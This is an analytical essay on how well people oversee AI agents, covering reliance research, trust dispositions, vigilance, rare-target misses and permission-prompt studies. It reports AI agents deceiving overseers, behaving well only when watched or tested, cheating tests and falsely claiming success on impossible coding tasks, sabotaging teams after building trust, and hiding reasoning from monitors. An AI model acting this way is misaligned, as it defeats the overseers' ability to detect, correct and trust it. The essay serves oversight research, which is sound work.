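Researchers increasingly study whether people rely on AI appropriately, since trust alone does not show this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. If the task is to detect bad advice, the miss rate measures over-reliance and the false-alarm rate measures under-reliance. Someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system will make good decisions on average,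 but is not relying on it appropriately by this definition.

By this standard, even a sensible decision can count as over-reliance. Participants answering science questions were right 67% of the time without help, and the better of their two assistants was right 71% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the assistant would be right in about 55% of disagreements. Someone with nothing else to go on should therefore always switch to its answer, even though they would then accept all of its wrong advice in those disagreements. Trusting the assistant less would make their decisions worse.

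The experiments also differ from most oversight work. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 used novices, and that 20 had people decide in steps, typically by answering before they saw the AI's advice. A developer who reviews an agent's code usually has not written their own version first, so they have no answer of their own to compare with it.

### When the record is misleading

Participants in *Adjust for Trust* learned the correct answer after every problem, which let them compare their trust with the assistant's performance. Successful deception removes this feedback, because the overseer believes the action was good and counts it as a success in the agent's record.

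Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them deceptive, and the overseer discovers one. On record, 99.9% of the actions appear good, but the true figure is 99%. If the agent deceived the overseer more skilfully, its record would look even better, so an overseer who matched their trust to the record would trust the agent more as it became more dangerous.

A system that behaves well only while someone is watching poses a harder problem. A long record is good evidence about ordinary errors. If an agent makes no mistakes in 1,000 actions, an overseer can be fairly confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, provided that future actions resemble past ones. But an honest agent and one that behaves well only when watched would both have spotless records under observation. Since such a record is equally probable in either case, by Bayes' rule it does not help the overseer distinguish between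 them, whether it covers ten actions or a thousand.

Lee and See wrote in 2004 that automation has no intentions of its own, although it reflects those of its designers. This was reasonable for a pump controller, but it leaves out an agent that pursues goals its designers did not intend.

Their account does suggest a reply, because it allows trust to rest not only on past performance but also on how the system works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, similarly argues that people judge a system from many kinds of cue. One person may use their own experience of it while another uses a certificate. One person's assessment can also become a cue for others, so an overseer can benefit from tests that somebody else ran.

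Tests can restore the missing feedback, because the tester can choose cases where the truth is already known. For example, a tester could give an agent an impossible task and check whether it reports success. But an agent that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being tested.

Suppose an agent misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks nobody is watching, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in 1% of tests. A hundred tests would have a 63% chance of catching it, and 300 would have a 95% chance. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will catch it, and everyone who relies on the tester's certificate will wrongly trust the agent.

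Knowing how a system works can help even if the system recognises every test. This knowledge is hard to get for a modern AI model, because developers train its behaviour instead of writing it line by line. The limits around the model are often easier to understand. An overseer who has confirmed that an agent has only read access to a database can be confident that it won't use that access to change the database, whatever its motives or record. This confidence does depend on the agent having no other access to the database.

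## Whether findings about people carry over to AI

The research on generalized trust and lie detection is almost entirely about people judging other people. It can guide the choice of an overseer for an AI system only if people who trust other people also trust machines, and only if the skills that expose a human liar also work on text, code and logs. Unlike with human workers, an employer may also have thousands of copies of the same AI agent at work, which changes the statistics.

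### Trusting people and trusting machines

In *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023) asked 90 young men in China how much they trusted other people, AI in general, and eight AI products, including Siri, a self-driving car and several humanlike robots. Those who trusted AI in general tended to trust the products too, but neither kind of trust had any clear relationship with trust in people. With only 90 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.2.

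Montag, Becker and Li (2024), in *On trust in humans and trust in artificial intelligence*, did find a positive relationship between the two kinds of trust in two larger samples, 954 people in Germany and 535 in Singapore. The two shared about 4% to 11% of their variance, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.33. The relationship was weaker in Germany.

*Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) reports a higher correlation, 0.45, among 669 adults. The difference may be due to method. The researchers asked matching questions about people and machines, and corrected for unreliable questionnaires. Without such a correction, a true correlation of 0.45 would appear as about 0.32 if each questionnaire had a reliability of 0.7.

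Even the highest of these correlations is too low to be much use in hiring. If trust in people and trust in machines both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.45, someone who trusts people more than 84% of the population does has about a 69% chance of trusting machines more than average. If the correlation is 0.2, the chance is about 58%, not much better than a coin toss. Employers who want to know whether a candidate trusts machines should ask about that directly.

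### What trust in machines predicts

In the study of 669 adults, participants watched short videos of two robots. Their self-reported propensity to trust machines predicted how much they trusted the robots, and whether they would use them, better than their propensity to trust people did.

Participants also imagined sending part of £10 to a stranger or to a robot, knowing that the sum would triple and that the recipient would decide how much to return. Both questionnaires predicted the amount sent about equally well for either recipient. Asking about machines therefore had an advantage in predicting opinions about robots, but not in predicting the one decision participants made, which involved no real money.

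This propensity also affects what people expect of an AI system they have not yet used. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 before seeing any results. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation raised the estimate by about 8 points. Someone who scored 4 would expect the AI to be about 17 points more accurate than someone who scored 2, without any more evidence.

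Experience seems to reduce such differences. In a 2008 study by Merritt and Ilgen, cited in *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020), people's disposition affected how trustworthy they thought an automated system was before they used it, but not after extensive use. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also suggests that evidence can override disposition. It varied how well AI applications performed and found that people who generally trust machines consistently trusted an application more only if it performed well.

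But an approver often never learns whether the work they approved was good, so their first impression could last much longer than it did in Merritt and Ilgen's study. That study also measured people's opinion of the system, not how much they relied on it.

Gibson and colleagues tested how people react when a partner breaks a promise. They had 49 students lend money to a partner, who used it to earn more by collecting boxes in a virtual maze. The partner was a person for some students and a small humanoid robot for others. The partner returned the promised sum for three rounds, then less than promised for two. Trust fell after the first broken promise, but less among students who generally trusted people.

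In Kosugi and Yamagishi's stories, by contrast, trusting readers reacted more strongly to bad news about a character. If Gibson and colleagues are right, a trusting overseer might be slow to respond to the first sign of trouble. But their result was barely statistically significant and appeared with only one of their two trust questionnaires. The sample was also small, so this is weak evidence that trusting people react either more or less than others.

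Disposition may also affect how closely people watch a machine. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes driving-simulator research by Li and others. People high in openness, a trait that includes curiosity, trusted automated driving less, checked on it more often, and took over the controls earlier and more frequently. Monitoring a simulated car is closer to an overseer's job than answering a questionnaire is. But people who take over more often may simply have a lower threshold for intervening, and other researchers have found conflicting results about openness.

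### Social actors or a separate kind of agent

Researchers disagree about why trust in people and trust in machines are related. One view, called "computers are social actors", is that people automatically apply to machines the social rules they use with each other. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people adjusted their moral judgements to match those of a group of AI avatars, much as they do with a group of humans. In the study of 669 adults, participants considered about 35% of the statements about machines' goodwill and integrity impossible to answer properly, yet their answers to these statements were as meaningful as their other answers. People may therefore judge a machine's character even if they would deny, on reflection, that it has one.

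The opposing view is that people have separate standards for machines. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes a "machine heuristic", the assumption that automation is safer and more trustworthy than people. Some people make this assumption more often than others. A person could therefore be suspicious of colleagues and still approve an agent's work without checking it carefully.

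Experiments that replace a human partner with a machine mostly support the first view. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020) had 1,077 people in the United States play a trust game against imaginary opponents. Calling the opponent a robot or an AI did not change how much participants trusted it, although they trusted opponents called "jdrx894" more than opponents called "Michael". Gibson and colleagues also found no difference between human and robot partners, but their study of 49 students was too small to rule one out.

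Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) compared the two views in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, a survey of 289 people in China and 288 in the United States. In both countries, people who trusted others more also tended to trust AI more, as the social view predicts. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had little trust in others were more likely to trust AI, because it seemed objective. That pattern is unlikely to hold in general, given how many samples show a positive relationship, but it could hold for tasks in which people particularly fear human bias.

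People in both countries trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. The speakers in lie detection experiments are usually strangers, so people might be even readier to believe an AI system than those experiments suggest. But the survey's examples of AI included robot vacuum cleaners and smart speakers, and people who trust those devices more than strangers might still hesitate to let an AI agent run payroll.

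The Chinese results suggest that the social view may fit some machines better than others. People with more experience of being deceived tended to be less trusting in general, and less trusting people tended to have less trust in both other people and physical devices such as robots. Zhang and colleagues found no such indirect link between deception and trust in chatbots and other software, which are closer to what most overseers supervise. They found none for either kind of AI in the American sample, but their measure of general willingness to trust had a reliability of only 0.26 there, so that result is weak evidence that no link exists. The survey was also taken at one time, so it cannot show that deception caused the distrust.

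### Reading text instead of faces

The trusting judges in Carter and Weber's study mentioned fidgeting and tone of voice, which the overseer of a coding agent can't observe. Even if the later replication had succeeded, trusting people might well have lost their advantage when judging an AI system.

Losing these cues may do little harm, because demeanour is a poor guide to human honesty. Checking claims against the facts works much better, and it should carry over to AI best because it does not depend on who or what made the claim.

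However, the way written advice is presented can influence people much as a speaker's demeanour does. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to the presentation of AI advice. Expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on an answer. Explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and citations can increase trust even when the sources give the answer little support. But being able to read the sources may help people identify wrong answers, so citations are more likely to mislead overseers who do not open them.

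*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites evidence that people became less accurate after reading ChatGPT's explanation for a wrong answer, and that people answering medical questions with the help of AI checked facts less often and did worse. A fluent explanation seems to make people more likely to believe an answer without making them more accurate, as with the human speakers in Levine's work on questioning.

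Knowing a speaker's incentives should also help with AI agents, because some tasks predictably lead them to misreport. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' tests of two models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. An overseer who knows this can check most carefully when an agent reports success on a task that looked too hard, without guessing what the agent wants.

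Behaviour over time is another source of evidence. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) used records from 25 trivia teams, each with three people and an AI assistant. The assistant helped its team for ten rounds, then exploited the trust it had gained to work against the team for 15. The researchers asked several AI models to identify the sabotage from the players' messages, choices and trust in each other, without the trivia questions.

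OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 were correct about 81% and 82% of the time when they saw ten rounds at once, with half of the samples taken from the harmful period. When shown a single round, models without special training called every round helpful, so they raised no falsealarms but missed every harmful round. This is an extreme version of the truth bias found in people. The judges were AI models, so the result does not show that people could find the same patterns. But it suggests that someone approving one action at a time lacks evidence that an auditor with the full record would have.

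### Warmth and persuasion

AI systems can also influence their overseers through conversation. An agent that seeks approval, or that developers have trained to win it, could try to get it by being friendly or by arguing well. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested both approaches with 407 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants read about a fictional city planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money to cover the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. After talking to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, they decided again. Everyone heard the same arguments, but for some the assistant added praise and emojis, and for some it related its explanations to their work or hobbies.

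Warmth had no detectable effect on people's trust in the assistant or on their decisions, but the assistant still seemed to influence them strongly. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed their minds. The plain version, with neither warmth nor personal references, reduced confidence in the experts the most.

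Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the assistant always spoke last and the experts could not reply. No participant heard the same arguments from a person, so the arguments themselves, rather than their source, may have changed people's minds. Participants also had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

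Yazan and colleagues note from earlier research that friendliness may matter more when people are unsure. They also cite evidence that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with the user. A warm model could then be a problem for an overseer even if its warmth persuades nobody, because its work is worse.

Detailed arguments may be more persuasive than charm. Yazan and colleagues describe a study of 77,000 people in which tailoring messages to the recipient did not make them more persuasive, but packing them with information did. Inaccurate claims could be as persuasive as accurate ones. An overseer on guard against flattery could easily miss this kind of persuasion. The AI judges that Chen and colleagues tested had the opposite weakness, since detailed accounts made them more suspicious. An employer should not assume that AI and human reviewers will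 react to a long justification in the same way.

The experiment also shows why a trust questionnaire may not identify who will follow an AI's advice. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to follow its advice. Agreeable participants trusted it more but were less likely to follow its advice. People who thought the assistant competent did follow its advice more often, but they rated its competence after deciding, so some may have rated it highly because they had just followed its advice.

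### One model, many copies

According to Levine's truth-default theory, a few prolific liars tell most human lies. Catching one of them is therefore little evidence about the next person, unless the two share an influence, such as a manager who rewards lying. But copies of one AI model all have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model behaves, so a fault in the weights is present in every copy.

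Suppose an employer has 20 contractors, each with an independent 5% chance of habitually reporting failed tests as passed. The chance that at least one has this habit is about 64%, but it is very unlikely that many do. Now suppose the employer instead has 20 copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model has this habit. The expected number of bad workers is still one, but there is a 95% chance that no copy has the habit and a 5% chance that all of them do.

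Catching one worker misreporting should therefore change an overseer's expectations about the others far more when the workers are copies of an AI model. Suppose that a worker with the habit misreports 20% of failed tests, and a worker without it misreports 0.1%. Before an auditor catches anyone, the chance that any given contractor or copy will misreport its next failed test is about 1.1%. If the auditor catches one contractor, the figure for the other contractors stays at 1.1%. If the auditor catches one copy, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the model has the habit from 5% to about 91%, and the figure for every other copy rises to about 18%.

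For an overseer with a d′ of 1.5, this change lowers the best threshold for flagging such reports by about 2.0, while the trusting and suspicious overseers' thresholds in the earlier example of 10,000 actions were only 1.0 apart. How an overseer responds to a single discovery can therefore matter more than whether they started out trusting or suspicious. An overseer who treats the caught copy as an isolated case, which works when judging people, will leave the threshold too high.

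The overseer needs to know what caused the bad action. If an attacker hid an instruction in a file that only one copy read, other copies may never encounter it. Even copies that share a fault will not all misbehave at once. GPT-5.5, for example, falsely claimed success in 29% of the samples on impossible tasks. A newer version of the model may lack the fault or have different ones.

Copies of an AI model share faults, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between people. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers, all written by one AI model, that indicate its successor is safe. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in 10 million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. An overseer who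 asks several copies of a model to check each other's work could be similarly misled.

Thousands of overseers may be working with the same AI model, which gives them an advantage that people judging strangers lack. A default opinion of strangers is useful when nothing is known about the person, but if overseers report what they find, each can start from the model's record instead of a general feeling about people or machines. The record will still be incomplete if the model's deceptions go unnoticed.

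### Bad work without a lie

Lie detection research is about deliberate lies. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research without intending to deceive anyone. One reason is that their mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the other model that it is being tested. The test result may then be worthless, even though the agent has not lied and has no hidden motive.

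Another reason is that developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 of the 100. If training removes errors in those same proportions, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain. Equally able reviewers would catch about 12 or 13 of these 45, so the share they catch would fall from 55% to 28%.

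The number of errors that get past the reviewers has dropped from 45 to about 32, while the number they catch has dropped from 55 to about 12. Reviewers who judge the model by the errors they find would think it had become more than four times as reliable, when it had become only about twice as reliable. Their trust would be too high even though nobody had deceived them, and a habit of looking for bad motives would not correct it.

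## Inattention when dangerous actions are rare

Overseers can miss subtle errors that they don't recognise, but they also miss actions that almost anyone would recognise as dangerous. Someone who approves a command that wipes a disk may have read it and wrongly trusted that the agent had a good reason. Or they may have clicked "approve" without reading it, and so made no judgement about the command.

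Inattention is hard to identify from an overseer's results, because it can look like poor ability combined with a high threshold. Suppose an overseer who reads a prompt refuses 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones, which gives a d′ (ability) of about 2.9 and a c (threshold) of about 0.2. If they read only 15% of prompts and approve the rest, they will refuse 13.5% of dangerous commands and 0.75% of safe ones. The usual formulas would then give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 1.8. An employer might conclude that this overseer is a mediocre judge who trusts too much, even though they judge well when they read the prompt. Warning them about deceptive agents would help only if it made them read more prompts.

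### Competing tasks

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who also has other tasks. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence of its effect on performance. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

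After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently recognise a failure, but missed many when they also had other work to attend to.

Trust might still explain why they neglected the monitoring. A person with three jobs has to take attention from one of them, and may take it from the one a trusted machine is already doing. But some of the people whose automation had constant reliability had unreliable automation, so they had less reason to trust it. Attitudes don't reliably predict how well people monitor either, since high scorers on the complacency questionnaire discussed earlier detected more failures than low scorers when reliability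 was constant.

In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Paying little attention to a machine can also be reasonable. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and careful reading takes 20 seconds per command and catches 90% of the harmful ones. An overseer would have to read for about six hours to catch each harmful command. That is worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a week's work, but not if anyone could undo it in ten minutes. But an overseer who skims because most mistakes are easy to fix will also skim past the rare serious one.

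### Long watches

Attention can decline even when a person has nothing else to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. Their accuracy dropped by roughly 10 percentage points after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have since found it in people who look for cyber intrusions, operate semi-automated trains or control industrial processes. Parasuraman and colleagues' sessions lasted only half an hour, which may be one reason people did well when monitoring was their only task.

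UK AISI expects people who audit AI systems to face a similar problem, and lists it among the questions it wants researchers to work on. But the comparison with Mackworth's clock is imperfect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until the overseer responds. An overseer who watches an agent work in real time is more like Mackworth's participants, because a command may have run before they look back at the screen.

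### Rare targets

People also miss things that stay in front of them, and they miss a larger share when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for a type of object. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Researchers later found the effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

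Professional training doesn't prevent the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible to it, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare. The paper calls the effect stubborn because many attempts to reduce it have failed.

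A prevalence of 1% is still ten times the rate of harmful actions in the earlier example of 10,000 actions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, some with a prevalence far below 1%. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole difference. Still, an overseer who has seen dozens of risky file deletions and reliably notices them could easily miss the first suspicious bank transfer.

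The prevalence effect has several explanations, with different implications for trust. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces both hits and false alarms. This suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner. Demanding more evidence is a change of criterion, which is sensible to some extent because the best threshold rises as bad cases become rarer. Rarity would then make even suspicious people act as if they were trusting.

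Haste may explain some misses in simple laboratory tasks, where people catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Cox also contrasts the prevalence effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people respond to rarity by broadening what they count as a target. For example, an auditor who has found no sabotage for months might start flagging untidy code, and so raise more false alarms.

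### Wandering minds

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether people miss rare targets because their minds wander. They analysed data from 60 people who each completed 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in half of the searches for 33 people and in 10% for the other 27. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. Participants were never told whether their answers were right, so they could not blame mind wandering because they had been told of a mistake.

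Dewis and colleagues found that people missed more targets when their minds were wandering, especially if targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, how common targets were added little to their predictions. Mind wandering explained more than they had expected, but they still concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

Mind wandering made people more likely both to miss a target and to report one that was not there. This is a loss of sensitivity, unlike the shift in criterion that Cox describes. An overseer who approves everything they don't read, by contrast, raises fewer false alarms. This difference may be because participants had to answer every search and had no obvious default, while approving is the obvious default for someone who wants an agent to keep working.

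Dewis and colleagues did not control when participants' minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the mistakes. Making targets rare clearly increased reported mind wandering only on searches that contained a target. Participants could not know beforehand which searches those were, so their reports may partly reflect what happened during the search. But being asked so often about mind wandering may have kept participants focused, which would make the study underestimate the effect.

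When no target was present, people whose minds were wandering took longer to answer correctly. This is a reason to be wary of using response time to measure an overseer's care, since a slow approval could come from either close reading or distraction.

### One dangerous command

The most direct evidence about overseers of AI agents comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a specially built test environment and answer its permission prompts. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

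Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during a session. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. At this level of attention, requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

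To estimate d′ and c, we also need the rate at which testers refused safe prompts, which Anthropic did not report. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe prompts at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That would make them poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and very reluctant to refuse either.

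| Assumed share of safe prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The estimate is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing different work. Ordinary users may refuse a safe command because they have changed their minds or want to do something themselves, and some of the commands they refuse are not safe. Testers with no stake in the project might refuse less often. The table shows that a modest change in the assumed rate moves d′ from respectable to almost zero, though c stays high throughout.

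### Trusting or not reading

The low estimate for d′ is questionable because the commands were clearly dangerous. A likelier explanation is that most testers did not read them. If a tester who reads such a command refuses it 90% of the time, the results imply that testers read about 15% of the prompts overall, 19% early in a session and less than 6% after 50 prompts.

However, the decline during a session could also reflect growing trust, because 50 harmless prompts are evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Suppose a tester first expects one prompt in 50 to be dangerous and later expects one in 100. If their d′ is 0.9, this should raise their best threshold by nearly 0.8, which would cut their hit rate from 17% to about 4%. Learning from experience could therefore explain the entire decline, even if testers read every prompt.

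But this explanation works only if testers found the dangerous commands hard to recognise. The same change in expectations would lower the hit rate of someone with a d′ of 2.9 only from 90% to about 85%. Someone who reads an obviously destructive command can refuse it even if they think such commands are rare. It is therefore more likely that people read less, although growing trust may be why they do.

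Some testers may also have read the command, seen the danger and approved it anyway, because they were working in an environment built for a study and not on their own projects. People with their own files at stake might do better. But a developer working alone on a deadline might do worse than the testers, who knew they were being evaluated.

The study did not measure testers' dispositions, so it cannot show whether suspicious testers caught more than trusting ones or read for longer before giving up. Anthropic also published it to support making the automated reviewer the default, and did not report how many safe commands the testers or the reviewer stopped. These limitations do not make the 13.6% figure implausible, but an independent study that recorded false alarms and reading times would be much more informative.

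Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose between the two methods, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier tasks. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so neither percentage describes ordinary use.

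### Approving commands, rejecting plans

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve commands reflexively. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who refused only harmful commands would approve 99.9% of all commands. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in ordinary use as a sign that many people approve reflexively, but judging that requires knowing which commands people refuse, which the rate doesn't show.

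The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, even though plans give people more to disagree with. Users apparently think more about a plan, which arrives less often and concerns something they care about.

Users may also think that choosing commands is the agent's job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and attributed each important decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user who leaves commands to the agent may see a permission prompt as an interruption rather than a question they need to answer.

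However, approving a good plan gives little protection against a bad command later. In the same sessions, each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Many users have also chosen not to be asked. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About 43% have a standing rule that lets it run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. These users may have decided carefully, but being suspicious afterwards makes no difference because they no longer see the prompts.

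### What experience does to attention

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who have used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the work that follows one instruction.

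Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong. If so, their attention has become more selective, and perhaps more useful. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions through its public programming interface are irreversible, so an overseer who examines every action equally spends nearly all their effort on reversible ones.

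The other reading is that experienced users have grown complacent and interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Other users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. A few of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but most interruptions look like attempts to steer the work. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

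Some of the rise in interruptions could simply result from greater use of automatic approval. Suppose people interrupt 3% of turns when they approve each action and 13% when actions are approved automatically, and that experience changes neither rate. Doubling the share of automatically approved sessions from 20% to 40% would then raise interruptions from 5% to 7%, half of the observed increase. The two rates would have to be about 1% and 21% to produce the full increase. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more than the switch to automatic approval alone would cause.

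That still does not show that experienced users are more vigilant. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten, so the figures may partly compare different people. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Either a better agent or less attentive staff could explain the drop in interventions.

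Both readings could be true of the same person. A developer may watch closely for the mistakes they have learned to expect from the agent, but not for kinds of harm they have never seen. They would interrupt more often and get better work, but would be no better protected against a rare deception. To find out, researchers would need to insert harmful actions into the work of new and experienced users and count how many each group stops.

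### Less reasoning to read

Even an attentive overseer depends on what the system gives them to read. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a human auditor can read this text, which can reveal why an agent took a step that looks harmless by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically monitor one AI model by having another review its actions and reasoning.

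This source of evidence is shrinking. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) then reported from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

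One of those tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. A model with this ability could also work out how to get a bad change past a reviewer without leaving any trace of its planning, though a mathematics test doesn't show that any model has done this.

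Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although this remains difficult when the reasoning is tens of thousands of words long. The test does not show how often they would leave content out without being told to.

Losing access to the agent's reasoning lowers d′ for both trusting and suspicious overseers. In the earlier example, a second independent clue raised an overseer's d′ from 1.5 to about 2.1. If that clue is the agent's reasoning, an overseer who wrongly flags 3% of good actions would catch about 59% of harmful ones if they saw both the reasoning and the command, and about 35% if they saw only the command. If the same overseer examined only 15% of the actions and approved the rest, they would catch about 9% of harmful actions with the reasoning and 5% without it.

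## Professions trained to doubt: auditors and police interrogators

Auditors and police interrogators also have to detect deception, and both professions encourage a habit of doubt. An auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they contain serious misstatements, from either honest error or fraud. An interrogator questions suspects, often hoping for a confession. Tests of people in both professions give some idea of what happens when employers teach suspicion instead of relying on temperament.

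### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Auditing standards require professional scepticism, which the international handbook of 2008 defined as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. Researchers disagree about what this means in practice, and *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments* (Quadackers, 2009) describes two interpretations. A neutral auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. An auditor with presumptive doubt assumes some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise, as forensic accountants generally do.

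In a 2009 review of the research, Nelson took neutrality to be the basic idea behind auditing standards, but defined scepticism in a way that is closer to presumptive doubt. If two auditors have the same information, the more sceptical one thinks a claim in the accounts is more likely to be wrong and needs more persuasive evidence before accepting it. In signal detection terms, this is a difference in criterion, so an auditor could be very sceptical by Nelson's definition and still be unable to tell fraudulent accounts from honest ones.

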